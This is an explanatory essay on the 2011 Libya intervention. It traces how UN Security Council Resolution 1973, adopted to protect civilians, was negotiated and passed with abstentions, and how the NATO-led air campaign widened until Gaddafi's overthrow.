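# Libya 2011: how a mandate to protect civilians ended in regime change, and what it did to Security Council agreement on force

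## How the Security Council authorizes force, and the Libyan crisis of early 2011

The 2011 military intervention in Libya was an air and naval campaign, led for most of its length by NATO, against the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled the country for 41 years. The UN Security Council authorized it on 17 March 2011 to protect civilians. By the time it ended in October, Libyan rebels had overthrown Gaddafi's government and killed him. Russia and China, which had let the authorization pass by abstaining, later said the campaign had breached it, and they cited Libya when they vetoed draft resolutions on Syria. The dispute is about what the Council permitted, and it is hard to follow without knowing the rules by which the Council authorizes force.

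### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the organization's founding treaty, bars member states from threatening or using force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". One of the two exceptions is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to keep the peace, and it must immediately report its actions to the Council. Governments that wanted to act in Libya in early 2011 could not rely on this exception, because Gaddafi's forces were attacking people inside Libya and had attacked no other member state.

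The other exception is authorization by the Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its members have read "threat to the peace" broadly. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, lists internal conflicts with a regional dimension among the situations that have qualified. Article 2(7) generally keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it expressly exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council can therefore treat a government's violence against its own population as grounds for enforcement.

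After that determination, the Council can act under Article 41 or Article 42. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as embargoes, asset freezes and the breaking of diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, which the Council may take if it considers that Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". Because of the words "would be", the Council can turn to force without trying sanctions first.

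The Charter's drafters meant the Council to have troops on call. Under Article 43, member states were to sign agreements placing forces at its disposal, and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, was to direct them. No state ever concluded such an agreement. The committee still meets but has little practical significance.

The Security Council has no army, so when it wants force used, it authorizes a coalition, a regional organization, or any willing member state to use it. This authorization, with its purpose and limits, is the mandate. The Council usually permits military force with the phrase "all necessary measures". No state is obliged to act, and those that do keep command of their own aircraft and ships, choose the targets, and decide how long to continue. Once the operation has begun, the Council can control it only through the resolution it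 has already adopted, any reports it has requested, and its ability to pass another resolution.

### Nine votes and no veto

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member can therefore veto a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen support it. No elected member has a veto, but any seven of the fifteen members can block a draft by withholding their votes, since only eight votes remain.

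The Council has never required all five permanent members to vote yes, although the phrase about concurring votes, taken literally, would. Sievers and Daws, in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, trace the practice of allowing abstentions to April 1946, when the Soviet representative abstained on a draft about Spain, remarking that a vote against would prevent its adoption. The Council declared the draft adopted. In 1947 the Syrian president of the Council stated that members who abstain intentionally "are not considered to have cast a veto", and nobody objected. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. In 1973 a resolution on a Middle East peace conference even passed on the votes of the ten elected members alone, with four permanent members abstaining and China not taking part.

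The United Nations' *Voting System* describes abstention as an option for a permanent member that does not fully agree with a proposal but does not wish to veto it. The member's reservations do not change the resolution's legal effect. In the Court's view, an abstaining member "does not signify its objection" to approval, and a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution has only to vote against it. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, however the vote was split.

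### The responsibility to protect

The debate on Libya also drew on the responsibility to protect (R2P), the principle that states must protect people from mass atrocities and that the Council may act when they fail. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* traces it to the 1990s, when outside powers failed to prevent atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans, and NATO's intervention in Kosovo drew criticism as a violation of the ban on force. A commission set up by the Canadian government proposed the concept in 2001, and UN members adopted a narrower version at their 2005 summit. Each state accepted a duty to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Members also declared themselves prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", where peaceful means are inadequate and national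 authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people. R2P is a political commitment and added no third exception to the ban on force, so a government that invokes it still needs nine Council votes and no veto.

### The uprising and Resolution 1970

Protests against Gaddafi began in Libya in mid-February 2011, shortly after uprisings had brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Security forces fired on the protesters. On 22 February, the Arab League denounced the use of live ammunition, heavy weapons and foreign mercenaries and suspended Libya's participation.

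Reliable casualty figures did not exist. In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011), held on 26 February, Lebanon's ambassador spoke of hundreds killed, Bosnia's of at least a thousand, and the Libyan delegate of thousands, though he included victims from earlier years. None of them named a source. The Libyan government's representatives, however, maintained in an account preserved by CRIN, a children's rights network, that the authorities had handled the protests of 15 February normally, that terrorist and criminal groups had then started an armed rebellion, and that the accusations rested on fabricated reports in hostile media.

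On 25 February 2011 the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body from the Security Council, decided to send an international commission of inquiry. The commission concluded that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity and war crimes, including murder, enforced disappearance and torture, according to a summary of its report in Réseau Multipol (2012). But the report came out a year after the Security Council had to decide. That February, ambassadors cited thinner evidence: statements by regional organizations, warnings from UN officials, and the word of Libya's own diplomats in New York, who had turned against Gaddafi.

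The diplomats' defection mattered a good deal. On 25 February the Libyan delegation appealed to the Council for a swift and courageous resolution, and the next day Libya's permanent representative sent a letter supporting the measures under discussion. That evening all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1970. The Council demanded an end to the violence, imposed an arms embargo, banned sixteen people from travelling, and froze the assets of Gaddafi and five of his children. It also referred the situation in Libya since 15 February to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011) has the resolution's full text.

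Libya had never joined the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, so a referral by the Council was the way to bring the country before the Court. The Council had made only one earlier referral, over Darfur in Sudan, and according to DIPublico's *Security Council Adopts Resolution 1970 (2011) with respect to Lybia* (2011), the Libyan referral was the first to be unanimous. It came with a concession in paragraph 6, under which people from other states outside the Rome Statute would answer only to their own courts for acts in any operation in Libya that the Council established or authorized. Brazil's ambassador objected to this exemption but voted for the resolution.

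The explanations of vote show how conditional the agreement was. India's ambassador would have preferred a more gradual approach, but he supported the resolution because African and Middle Eastern members believed that a referral to the International Criminal Court would stop the violence, and because the Libyan letter had called for one. China's ambassador cited the special situation in Libya and the views of Arab and African countries. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that only political means could bring a settlement and that the resolution gave no sanction, "even indirect", for forceful interference in Libya's affairs. He was right that the resolution did not authorize force, because the Council had specified in the text that it was acting under Article 41, which covers measures short of force.

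Other speakers were already looking further ahead. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, repeated President Obama's statement of that day that a leader who holds on to power only by mass violence against his own people has lost the legitimacy to rule and should leave. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, warned that "even bolder action may become necessary". France's Gérard Araud said the resolution recalled both each state's duty to protect its population and the international community's duty to intervene when a state fails. The resolution mentions only the first duty, in a single line of the preamble about the Libyan authorities' responsibility. Within an hour of the unanimous vote, two permanent members were giving quite different accounts of what the resolution would lead to.

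### Two regional answers

The resolution did not stop the fighting. By early March the uprising had become a civil war, with the opposition based in the eastern city of Benghazi. Its leaders had formed the National Transitional Council (NTC), which claimed to represent the country. Gaddafi's forces then began to retake ground.

African governments responded with mediation. At a meeting of heads of state on 10 March, the Peace and Security Council of the African Union (2011) condemned the indiscriminate use of force, "whoever it comes from", and rejected "any foreign military intervention, whatever its form". It created a committee of five heads of state to talk to all the Libyan parties and promote a dialogue on reform. The members came from Mauritania, Congo, Mali, South Africa and Uganda (Alwihda Info, *The African Union announces the composition of the Ad-hoc High Level Committee*, 2011).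 Under this plan, Gaddafi's government was one of the parties to a settlement, and the communiqué took note of its stated commitment to reform. The committee was slow to start. *Letter dated 18 March 2011 from the President of the Security Council* (Li, 2011) forwarded an African Union notice that gave 19 March as the date for the committee's trip to Tripoli, two days after the Security Council had voted on force.

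The Arab League, by contrast, asked the Security Council to impose a no-fly zone, a ban on flights that foreign air forces enforce by patrolling and, if necessary, shooting. Its foreign ministers made the request at a meeting in Cairo on 12 March. They needed the Council's authorization because Article 53 of the Charter bars regional organizations from taking enforcement action without it. All the League's members except Syria and Algeria backed the request, according to PBS NewsHour's *Arab League Backs No-Fly Zone in Libya* (2011).

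The full text, which the League's observer at the UN sent to the Council (Mahmassani (2011), in *Letter dated 14 March 2011 from the Permanent Observer*), is more ambiguous than the headlines. The ministers wanted a no-fly zone "on Libyan military aircraft" and safe havens in areas exposed to bombardment, and they called both precautionary measures. They did not specify who would guard the safe havens, or how. In the preamble they rejected "all forms of foreign intervention in Libya" and warned that inaction would lead to it. It is hard to see how foreign aircraft could enforce a no-fly zone without intervening in Libya. Perhaps the ministers meant only a very limited operation, or perhaps they accepted the wording to get a text that nearly everyone could support. They were blunter about the Libyan authorities, saying that they had "forfeited all legitimacy" and that the League would cooperate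 with the NTC.

This was awkward for the Security Council because several members had justified their February votes by citing the shared view of Arab and African organizations, which now disagreed about the use of force. South Africa now sat on both the Council and the mediation committee. Lebanon, the Council's only Arab member, took up the League's request.

### The eve of the vote

Council members met in closed consultations on Monday 14 March, at Lebanon's request. Security Council Report (2011), an independent organization that follows the Council's work, reported at the time that Britain and France favoured a no-fly zone, other European members were more cautious, and the United States was still studying its options. It also reported that China and Russia appeared to oppose any military option "without a trigger event", and that Brazil and India had reservations. The talks produced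 no consensus. Russia had questions about the proposal, according to RNZ's *No consensus after UN talks on Libya no-fly zone*, while Araud urged the Council to move faster because of the counter-offensive.

That counter-offensive was moving east towards Benghazi. Supporters of intervention feared a massacre if Gaddafi's troops took the city. Analysts have disputed the basis for that fear ever since. Besheer (2011) reported in *UN Security Council Reviewing Libya No Fly Zone Proposal* that on Tuesday 15 March loyalist forces stepped up their attacks on opposition strongholds, and Lebanon, France and Britain presented a draft resolution that included a no-fly zone. Diplomacy was still under way, at least formally, and the Secretary-General's envoy, the former Jordanian foreign minister Abdul Ilah Khatib, had just arrived in Tripoli for talks.

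On the evening of 16 March, Churkin told reporters that Russia had offered the Council an alternative resolution calling for a ceasefire. Rice replied that the Council had already demanded an end to the violence in Resolution 1970 and that enforcement was now needed. A Western spokesperson added that repeating a demand Gaddafi had ignored would send the wrong signal.

The draft needed nine votes, so seven members would have to withhold theirs to block it. Only four, China, Russia, Brazil and India, had doubts. Unless three more governments joined them, only a Russian or Chinese veto could stop the draft.

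## What Resolution 1973 said and how it passed

The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on the evening of 17 March 2011, with ten members in favour and none against. The four doubters, Brazil, China, India and Russia, abstained, and only Germany joined them. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) has the full text and a summary of each speech. More than half of the resolution's 29 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Council acts, deal with sanctions, and the later quarrel was about a few of the others.

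### The operative text

At the end of the preamble, the Council determined that the situation in Libya was still a threat to international peace and security and said it was acting under Chapter VII. It named no specific article, although it had cited Article 41 in Resolution 1970.

In paragraph 1 the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire and an end to all attacks on civilians. It did not specify whom it meant, so the demand seems to cover the rebels as well as the government. In paragraph 3 it addressed only the Libyan authorities, demanding that they obey international law, protect civilians and let aid through.

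Paragraph 2, on a political solution, uses softer wording. The Council stressed the need for a solution that "responds to the legitimate demands of the Libyan people". It noted that the Secretary-General was sending his envoy, and the African Union its committee of heads of state, to promote a dialogue leading to political reforms. This wording created no obligations, and the Council did not require states to wait for mediation before using force.

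Paragraph 4, the main authorization of force, allowed any member state that had notified the Secretary-General to take "all necessary measures", alone or through a regional organization, "to protect civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", including Benghazi. Because the wording covered places as well as people, governments could argue that they were entitled to defend a whole city with rebel fighters inside it. The Council excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". It also let states act "notwithstanding" the arms embargo it had imposed in February, and lawyers have since disagreed about whether this allowed states to arm the rebels.

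Paragraphs 6 to 8 set up the no-fly zone. The Council banned all flights in Libyan airspace except humanitarian flights, evacuations and the aircraft of states enforcing the resolution, and it authorized all necessary measures to enforce the ban. Paragraph 8 alone gave states enough authority to keep Gaddafi's aircraft on the ground, but paragraph 4 separately allowed them to attack tanks, artillery and troops that threatened civilians.

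The reporting duties were stricter for the no-fly zone than for the rest of the bombing. Under paragraph 11, states enforcing the flight ban had to inform the Secretary-General and the head of the Arab League immediately of what they did and supply a concept of operations (an outline military plan). For action under paragraph 4, the Council only requested that they inform the Secretary-General, who would pass the information on. Paragraph 12 required him to report on the whole resolution within seven days and monthly after that. None of these provisions gave him or the Council the power to approve plans or targets.

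In paragraph 28, the Council promised to keep "the actions of the Libyan authorities under continuous review" and said it was ready to strengthen, suspend or lift the measures it had imposed, depending on whether those authorities complied. It made no similar promise to review the conduct of the states using force.

### What the resolution left out

The authorizations of force had no end date, so they would last until the Council adopted another resolution. In paragraph 24, by contrast, the drafters created a panel of experts to help monitor the sanctions and gave it an initial term of one year.

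The resolution also does not define when civilians are safe. A city might count as safe once the army has lifted its siege, once the troops have returned to barracks, or only once the government that sent them has fallen. Paragraph 4 is compatible with all three standards and left the choice, at least initially, to the states doing the bombing.

No commander appears in the text, and neither does NATO. Several states or coalitions could have notified the Secretary-General and run separate operations.

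The Council also set no limits on targets or weapons beyond excluding an occupation force. The general laws of war still applied, but the Council could have added to them. On the smaller matter of searching ships and aircraft for smuggled arms, it limited states to "all measures commensurate to the specific circumstances", but it included no such qualifier in paragraph 4.

The Council neither called for the removal of Gaddafi's government nor ruled it out. The resolution names him only in the annexes, to explain why relatives and state companies are on the sanctions lists. Some of the wording suggests a settlement with the existing government. The Council reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and in paragraph 2 it spoke of dialogue and reforms. But it also referred, during an uprising against Gaddafi, to the "legitimate demands of the Libyan people" without defining them.

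### The vote and the speeches

China's ambassador, Li Baodong, chaired the meeting, which lasted 55 minutes. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, had come to New York to introduce the draft and told the Council it had very little time left, "perhaps only a matter of hours". After the vote, every other member except Gabon explained its position.

Supporters stressed that the sole objective was to protect civilians, according to the United Nations summary. Rice described the purpose the same way and added that the Libyan people should decide their country's future. But the speakers for Britain, Lebanon and Colombia also said the regime had lost its legitimacy. The bluntest words about Gaddafi came from Germany, which abstained. Its ambassador, Peter Wittig, said the Council intended to stop the violence and send Gaddafi and his associates the message "that their time is over". He added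 that Germany saw great risks in the use of force, including large-scale loss of life and a long war that could spread, and would send no troops. Governments on both sides of the vote openly wanted Gaddafi gone, but the text the Council adopted did not mention removing him.

Russia's Vitaly Churkin complained that the work on the resolution had not followed Council practice. He said many questions had gone unanswered, including how the measures would be enforced, which states would enforce them, and what the limits of the engagement would be. The Moscow Times' *Details Sought on Libya No-Fly Plan* (2011) quotes him making the same objection after the closed consultations of 14 March, when he told reporters that demanding speed without answering "those fundamental questions" was just "beating the air". On 17 March he maintained that an immediate ceasefire was the best way to save lives and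 recalled that Russia had proposed one. He added that Russia had not prevented the resolution's adoption.

After the meeting, Rice conceded to reporters that the Council had acted too fast to answer some questions immediately, but she insisted that the Americans and others had been very clear about their intentions. At least one of Churkin's questions remained unsettled. Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, promised that partners in NATO and the Arab League were ready to act, but the NATO allies had not agreed on any role for the alliance.

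Li made much the same complaint. He said that China had asked specific questions and received no answers, that it had "serious difficulty" with the resolution, and that it opposed force while peaceful means remained. He explained that China had let the resolution pass because it attached importance to the requests of the Arab League and the African Union. The mention of the African Union is odd, since it had rejected foreign military intervention only a week earlier. China may have given more weight to the votes of the Council's three African members, Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa, which all supported the draft.

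India's representative said the Council was acting on very little clear information, because the Secretary-General's envoy had not yet reported, and that nobody could be certain who would enforce the measures. Brazil objected to paragraph 4. Its ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, noted that the measures went beyond what the Arab League had requested and feared that force would do "more harm than good" to the civilians it was supposed to protect.

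South Africa voted in favour, although it sat on the African Union's mediation committee. Its ambassador, Baso Sangqu, said the crisis was fast becoming a civil war and backed the committee's mission. He said the Council had acted responsibly in answering the call of the Libyan people, and he hoped that states would fully implement "the letter and spirit" of the resolution.

### How the draft took shape

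*Power in practice* (Adler-Nissen and Pouliot 2014) is the most detailed reconstruction of the negotiations. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them in New York with diplomats from 25 countries, including 13 of the Council's 15 members. All but one of the sources insisted on confidentiality, so readers can rarely tell which country a source represents. Diplomats also like to exaggerate their own part in a success. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot acknowledge this and checked the accounts with other insiders or against press reports.

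Work on a no-fly zone had begun before the Arab League asked for one. The Moscow Times' *UN Diplomats Say Russia Is a Hard Sell on Libya* (2011) reported on 8 March that Britain and France were preparing a text in close consultation with the United States and Germany. Britain "held the pen", UN jargon for writing the drafts to which others react. Its first draft contained no provision on military force, according to Adler-Nissen and Pouliot. But somebody has to enforce a no-fly zone, so they probably mean that the draft contained nothing like the later paragraph 4.

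Washington's change of position transformed the draft. Traub (2012), in *The Point Guard*, a magazine profile of Rice, says that in the week before the vote she questioned whether a no-fly zone would work and sent her deputy to important meetings. Privately, she was urging the White House to intervene and had told her staff to prepare a resolution authorizing force. On the evening of Tuesday 15 March, just before Obama met his senior advisers, Rice phoned key ambassadors to say that the United States would not endorse a no-fly zone. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, could promise that some Arab countries would join a bombing campaign, and Rice thought she could get the Council to authorize one. Three hours after her first calls, Rice phoned the ambassadors again to say that the United States would push for bombing.

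Traub writes that some allies half believed the Americans were making impossible demands to hide their unwillingness to act. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot heard the same suspicion, that Washington was asking for so much in the text in order to provoke a veto.

Accounts differ on who wrote the final version. In Traub's telling, Rice took her own resolution out of a drawer and presented it to the Council on 16 March. Kellerhals (2011), in *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya*, an article for the State Department's own information service, writes that France and Britain drafted the text, Lebanon introduced it, and the United States joined as a sponsor before the vote. Most likely, the British draft remained the base and the stronger language on force was added to meet the American demand.

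That demand created a difficulty with the Arab League, which did not want Western troops in Libya. Lebanon's diplomats suggested excluding a "foreign occupation force". Adler-Nissen and Pouliot consider this phrase key to overcoming Russian opposition, and one Western diplomat told them it was unusual language and "a very political wording". Just Security's *Heed the Lessons from 2011 Libya to Prevail in Ukraine Today* recounts that Clinton also called Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, from Tunis, told him that the United States was not seeking to put "boots on the ground", and persuaded him to abstain.

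### What the United States told the Council

Rice was explicit about the bombing. By her later account to Traub, she told the Council on 16 March, "It's airstrikes; it's aggressive use of air power," and added that she did not want anyone to accuse her of a bait-and-switch six months later. On Obama's instructions, she also made clear that the United States would not act without the Council's authorization.

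Newspapers from that week support Rice's account, which she gave after Russia had accused the West of betrayal over Libya, when she had reason to remember herself as candid. The Guardian's *Authorise Libya Air Strikes, US Urges UN* (2011) reported before the vote that, according to Rice, the new resolution would authorize the bombing of tanks and heavy artillery. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. considering military actions beyond no-fly zone to stop Kadafi* (2011) gave the purposes as protecting civilians and halting the government's advances against the rebels. A diplomat whom Adler-Nissen and Pouliot interviewed also recalled that when Rice explained what the intervention would entail, the Germans objected that they had not signed up for this.

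Rice described the means of the campaign in such detail that no member of the Council could have been surprised when aircraft attacked Libyan ground forces. But in none of these accounts does she tell the Council that the bombing would go on until Gaddafi fell, so an ambassador who had listened to every word might still not have known when the operation would stop.

### One vote to spare, and perhaps less

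The vote of ten to none was closer than it looks. One Western diplomat told Adler-Nissen and Pouliot that Nigeria had decided to vote the same way as South Africa. If so, a South African abstention would have left the draft with eight votes, and it would have failed without a veto. The same diplomat claimed that the South African mission had no instructions until the last minute, which delayed the vote. The meeting, scheduled for six o'clock, did open 25 minutes late. But Lee reported before the vote that South Africa was expected to vote yes, so the outcome may have been less uncertain than the diplomat suggested.

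The sponsors won these votes partly by moving quickly. France had the draft "put in blue" unusually early, which marked it as nearly ready for a vote. One diplomat recalled that the Russians did not know how to respond. Sceptics had little time to hold side meetings and agree on a common position. The sponsors also bypassed ambassadors and appealed directly to their capitals, and two interviewees mentioned strong French pressure on Gabon. Some elected members complained of "press harassment", in which Western diplomats told journalists that a particular country was blocking efforts to save Libyans.

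Fear for Benghazi was also a major reason the resolution passed. The Americans asked members whether they wanted another Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces massacred thousands of Muslim men and boys in 1995. Bosnia's ambassador answered from experience that air strikes had eventually brought peace, and one person present called this the turning point. Gaddafi helped his opponents by warning the people of Benghazi before the vote that his forces were coming that night and would find them in their closets, according to Just Security. One diplomat told the researchers that sceptical governments did not have enough information to call the Western account a lie.

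### Why vague wording passed

The Council never voted on a more precise draft, so how one would have fared can only be inferred from what the governments wanted. A resolution limited to a no-fly zone would have matched the Arab League's request and might have attracted Brazil or India. But the United States had told its allies that it would not endorse one, because grounding Gaddafi's aircraft would not stop his tanks. If the draft had made removing Gaddafi a goal, it is hard to imagine Russia and China abstaining, or South Africa voting to overthrow a government with which its president was supposed to mediate. A draft that ruled out his removal would have required the United States, Britain and France to guarantee the position of a man whose legitimacy they had publicly denied. The sponsors left the subject out of the text, so none of these governments had to take a position on it in the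 vote.

The clause on occupation worked similarly. It let Lebanon's ambassador assure Arab governments that foreigners would not occupy "even an inch" of Libya, and it gave the Russians something close to the promise Clinton had made to Lavrov. But the sponsors had not accepted a ban on all foreign soldiers, which would have been simple to write. The mention of the African Union's mission in paragraph 2 made it easier for South Africa to vote for force and still claim to support mediation. One Asian delegate later complained that the Western powers discarded the South Africans as soon as they had their votes.

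The sponsors could hardly name a commander. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot found that in the first weeks of March most NATO members were reluctant to see the alliance involved or flatly against it, and France did not want NATO in charge. To answer Churkin's question about who would enforce the resolution, the sponsors would first have had to settle that dispute while Gaddafi's troops were approaching Benghazi.

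The resolution's vagueness also reduced support for it. Russia, China and India all cited unanswered questions as a reason for abstaining, and a tighter text might have won over at least India. Germany and Brazil, however, had doubts about force itself, which better drafting would not have removed. A Russian abstention was enough for the sponsors because it avoided a veto.

The wording was only part of why the resolution passed. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot mostly emphasise the skill of British and French diplomats, but concede that these diplomats would probably have had far less room for manoeuvre if governments had not so widely despised Gaddafi. A diplomat from one of the elected members thought that, given the press coverage, a Russian or Chinese veto would have been too damaging to sustain.

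## How the campaign came to end with Gaddafi's overthrow

On 18 March 2011, the day after the vote, Libya's foreign minister declared a ceasefire. But government forces kept shelling Misrata, the one large western city the rebels still held, and advancing on Benghazi. President Obama announced terms that he said were not negotiable. They did not require Gaddafi to resign, but his forces had to stop their advance on Benghazi, pull back from Ajdabiya, Misrata and Zawiya, and restore water, electricity and gas.

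### The first strikes

Government tanks reached Benghazi on 19 March. French aircraft destroyed armoured vehicles near the city that day, and American and British naval forces fired more than 110 cruise missiles. Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces at the time, later told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry into the war that the French had bombed four hours before the agreed start, which he put down to "French élan". The record of the hearing, *Oral evidence* (2016), contains unusually frank testimony about how the campaign's aims changed.

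The attack on Benghazi soon collapsed. Richards and his staff had planned for Britain to evacuate its citizens first and then help stop the city from falling. A pause would follow, perhaps with a ceasefire, so that politicians could try again to negotiate. If Gaddafi refused to talk and civilians were still in danger, the bombing might have to resume. Britain's allies did not accept the pause. Richards said the idea got little support in London either, because events were moving so fast.

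Richards thought the allies could have insisted on some kind of ceasefire, since the rebels depended on their support. But the rebels had the momentum and saw no need to stop. "What we had not realised is that we did not own the process," he told the committee. He was describing his own caution five years later, when Libya had gone badly and that caution looked wise. He also admitted that the pause had proved impossible in practice. A halt after Benghazi would have left Misrata under siege, and Gaddafi's troops had ignored their own government's ceasefire on the day it was declared. Still, the allies never tested whether Gaddafi would bargain once he had lost the chance to take Benghazi.

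The aircraft followed the fighting west instead. Coalition strikes broke the army's hold on Ajdabiya, which the rebels took on 26 March. The rebels then drove through Brega and Ras Lanuf towards Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, before his troops pushed them back. Within about a week, the coalition had gone from stopping the army's advance on Benghazi to clearing the way for a rebel advance on Sirte. No government announced a change of policy. Amr Moussa, the head of the Arab League, had complained on 20 March that the bombing went beyond the no-fly zone his organization had requested, though he soon softened his criticism. On 28 March, Obama told Americans that it would be a mistake to broaden the military mission to include regime change.

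### NATO takes command

The United States led the first phase, Operation Odyssey Dawn, but wanted to hand over command quickly. France would have been happy with a French-British operation. Richards did not think the two countries had the headquarters to run a war, and recalled that he had to get "very steely with one or two people" about this. Italy would take part only if NATO was in charge. Turkey wanted a say over strikes on ground forces, and France wanted to deny it one.

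NATO took over the campaign in stages. NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011) gives 23 March as the start of its arms embargo, 25 March for the no-fly zone and 31 March for the protection of civilians, when the alliance took control of all military operations. A Canadian general, Charles Bouchard, commanded them from Naples under the political direction of the North Atlantic Council, in which every NATO member sits.

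On 29 March, governments that supported the intervention met in London and founded the Contact Group, which included Arab states and offered what NATO's ministers called "wider political guidance". The arrangement was convenient because the Contact Group could call for Gaddafi to go while NATO described its task as protecting civilians, although many governments belonged to both.

### A ceasefire accepted in Tripoli and refused in Benghazi

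The African Union's mediators met in Mauritania on 19 March, the day the bombing began. They were due to fly to Libya the next day but could not get permission. They reached Tripoli on 10 April, led by South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, whose government had voted for the use of force. Their plan called for an immediate ceasefire, access for humanitarian aid, protection of foreign nationals, including African migrant workers, and talks among the Libyan parties about a transition and political reform. Zuma announced that Gaddafi had accepted the plan and called on NATO to stop bombing to give the ceasefire a chance.

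The next day the mediators took the plan to Benghazi, and the NTC rejected it. Its chairman, Mustafa Abdul Jalil, objected that the plan did not require Gaddafi and his sons to leave. The NTC also had good reason to doubt the government's word, because government forces were still shelling Misrata. The air campaign also allowed the NTC to hold out for Gaddafi's departure. A month earlier it had been close to losing its capital, and a ceasefire on almost any terms would have saved it. The governments that supplied the aircraft did not press it to settle for less.

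It is impossible to know whether Gaddafi's acceptance was sincere. A ceasefire would have left him in control of Tripoli and most of the west, with his own future still to be negotiated, so he had plenty to gain by agreeing and then delaying. Around the start of July, African leaders offered a revised plan under which he would stay out of the talks. The NTC rejected that too, saying it would still leave him in power.

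### What it would take to stop

The foreign ministers of NATO and its partners in the operation met in Berlin on 14 April. RFE/RL reported from the meeting that three weeks of strikes had failed to tip the balance in the rebels' favour. In a joint statement published by NATO, the ministers promised to keep up the pressure until three conditions were met. All attacks and threats of attack against civilians had to end. The government had to verifiably withdraw its forces to their bases from every populated area they had forcibly entered, occupied or besieged. It also had to let humanitarian aid reach everyone who needed it.

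Gaddafi could in theory have met these conditions and stayed in office, but it would have been very hard. The ministers listed a dozen places that his forces had to leave, including Zawiya, a city near Tripoli that his army had already retaken. They did not require the rebels to stay where they were. He would have had to give up the approaches to Tripoli and trust that nobody would use them to attack the city.

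The ministers also declared that Gaddafi and his regime had "lost all legitimacy" and endorsed the Contact Group's call for him to leave power. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary general, described the conditions differently at his press conference that day. As quoted by NATO (2011), he left out humanitarian access and required a credible ceasefire "paving the way for a genuine political transition", a condition the government could fail to meet even if it withdrew its tanks.

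On 15 April, newspapers in Britain, France and the United States published *Joint article on Libya*, signed by the three countries' leaders. Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and "not to remove Qadhafi by force". They also wrote that NATO and its partners had to continue their operations for as long as he was in power, so that civilians stayed protected and "the pressure on the regime builds". They connected the two positions by arguing that towns which had held out against Gaddafi would face "a fearful vengeance" under any deal that kept him in power.

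The three leaders' statement was new in linking the end of the bombing to Gaddafi's departure. Shackle (2011), in *Obama, Sarkozy and Cameron*, a report published the same day, called it their first explicit statement that they sought regime change, but Obama and Sarkozy had both said in February that Gaddafi should go. Resolution 1973 had not specified when civilians would count as safe. A day after the ministers in Berlin said this would be when the army returned to its bases, the three leaders made it depend on Gaddafi's removal.

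NATO never formally adopted the leaders' answer, but their three governments had pushed hardest for the resolution, and the alliance could hardly fight the war without them. Gaddafi now had little reason to believe that meeting the Berlin conditions would end the air strikes, so he had little incentive to meet them.

### Command posts, advisers and arms

The campaign's targets widened too. In late March the coalition had mainly struck air defences and troops in the field, although on the second day a missile hit a building in Bab al-Aziziya, Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli. NATO bombed the compound again on 25 April. On 30 April it struck a house in the capital, and the Libyan government said the strike had killed Gaddafi's son Saif al-Arab and three of his grandchildren. Bouchard replied that NATO had hit a command centre and did not target individuals.

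The military case for these attacks was that cutting Gaddafi's forces off from their orders would make it harder for them to shell and besiege Misrata. But Gaddafi ran his forces through relatives and close aides, so the command sites were largely places where he might be found. It is unclear from the record whether those who approved the targets hoped to kill him.

Britain announced on 19 April that it would send officers to Benghazi to advise the rebels on organization and communications, and France and Italy soon followed. Richards told the Commons committee that Britain had only "a few people" with the rebels, mostly in the rear. Crispin Blunt, the committee's chair, suggested that Britain had in effect been the rebels' air force, with help from people on the ground. Richards accepted the main point but said air power was "a facilitator, not a guarantee of victory". He was not certain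 that Gaddafi would have fallen as he did without the militias and Britain's Arab allies.

Those allies did what Western governments had ruled out for themselves. Qatar sent weapons to the rebels, and after Gaddafi's death its chief of staff acknowledged that hundreds of Qatari soldiers had served in Libya. Richards said the Qataris and Emiratis had played a major role in the ground operation's success. France also parachuted arms to fighters in the Nafusa Mountains, south-west of Tripoli. When French officials confirmed the drops at the end of June, they said the weapons were for civilians who needed to defend themselves.

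Throughout this period, NATO ships enforced the arms embargo. Their crews hailed more than 3,100 vessels, boarded about 300 and turned away eleven, according to NATO. Weapons still reached the rebels, and the mountain fighters France had armed were among those who later marched on Tripoli.

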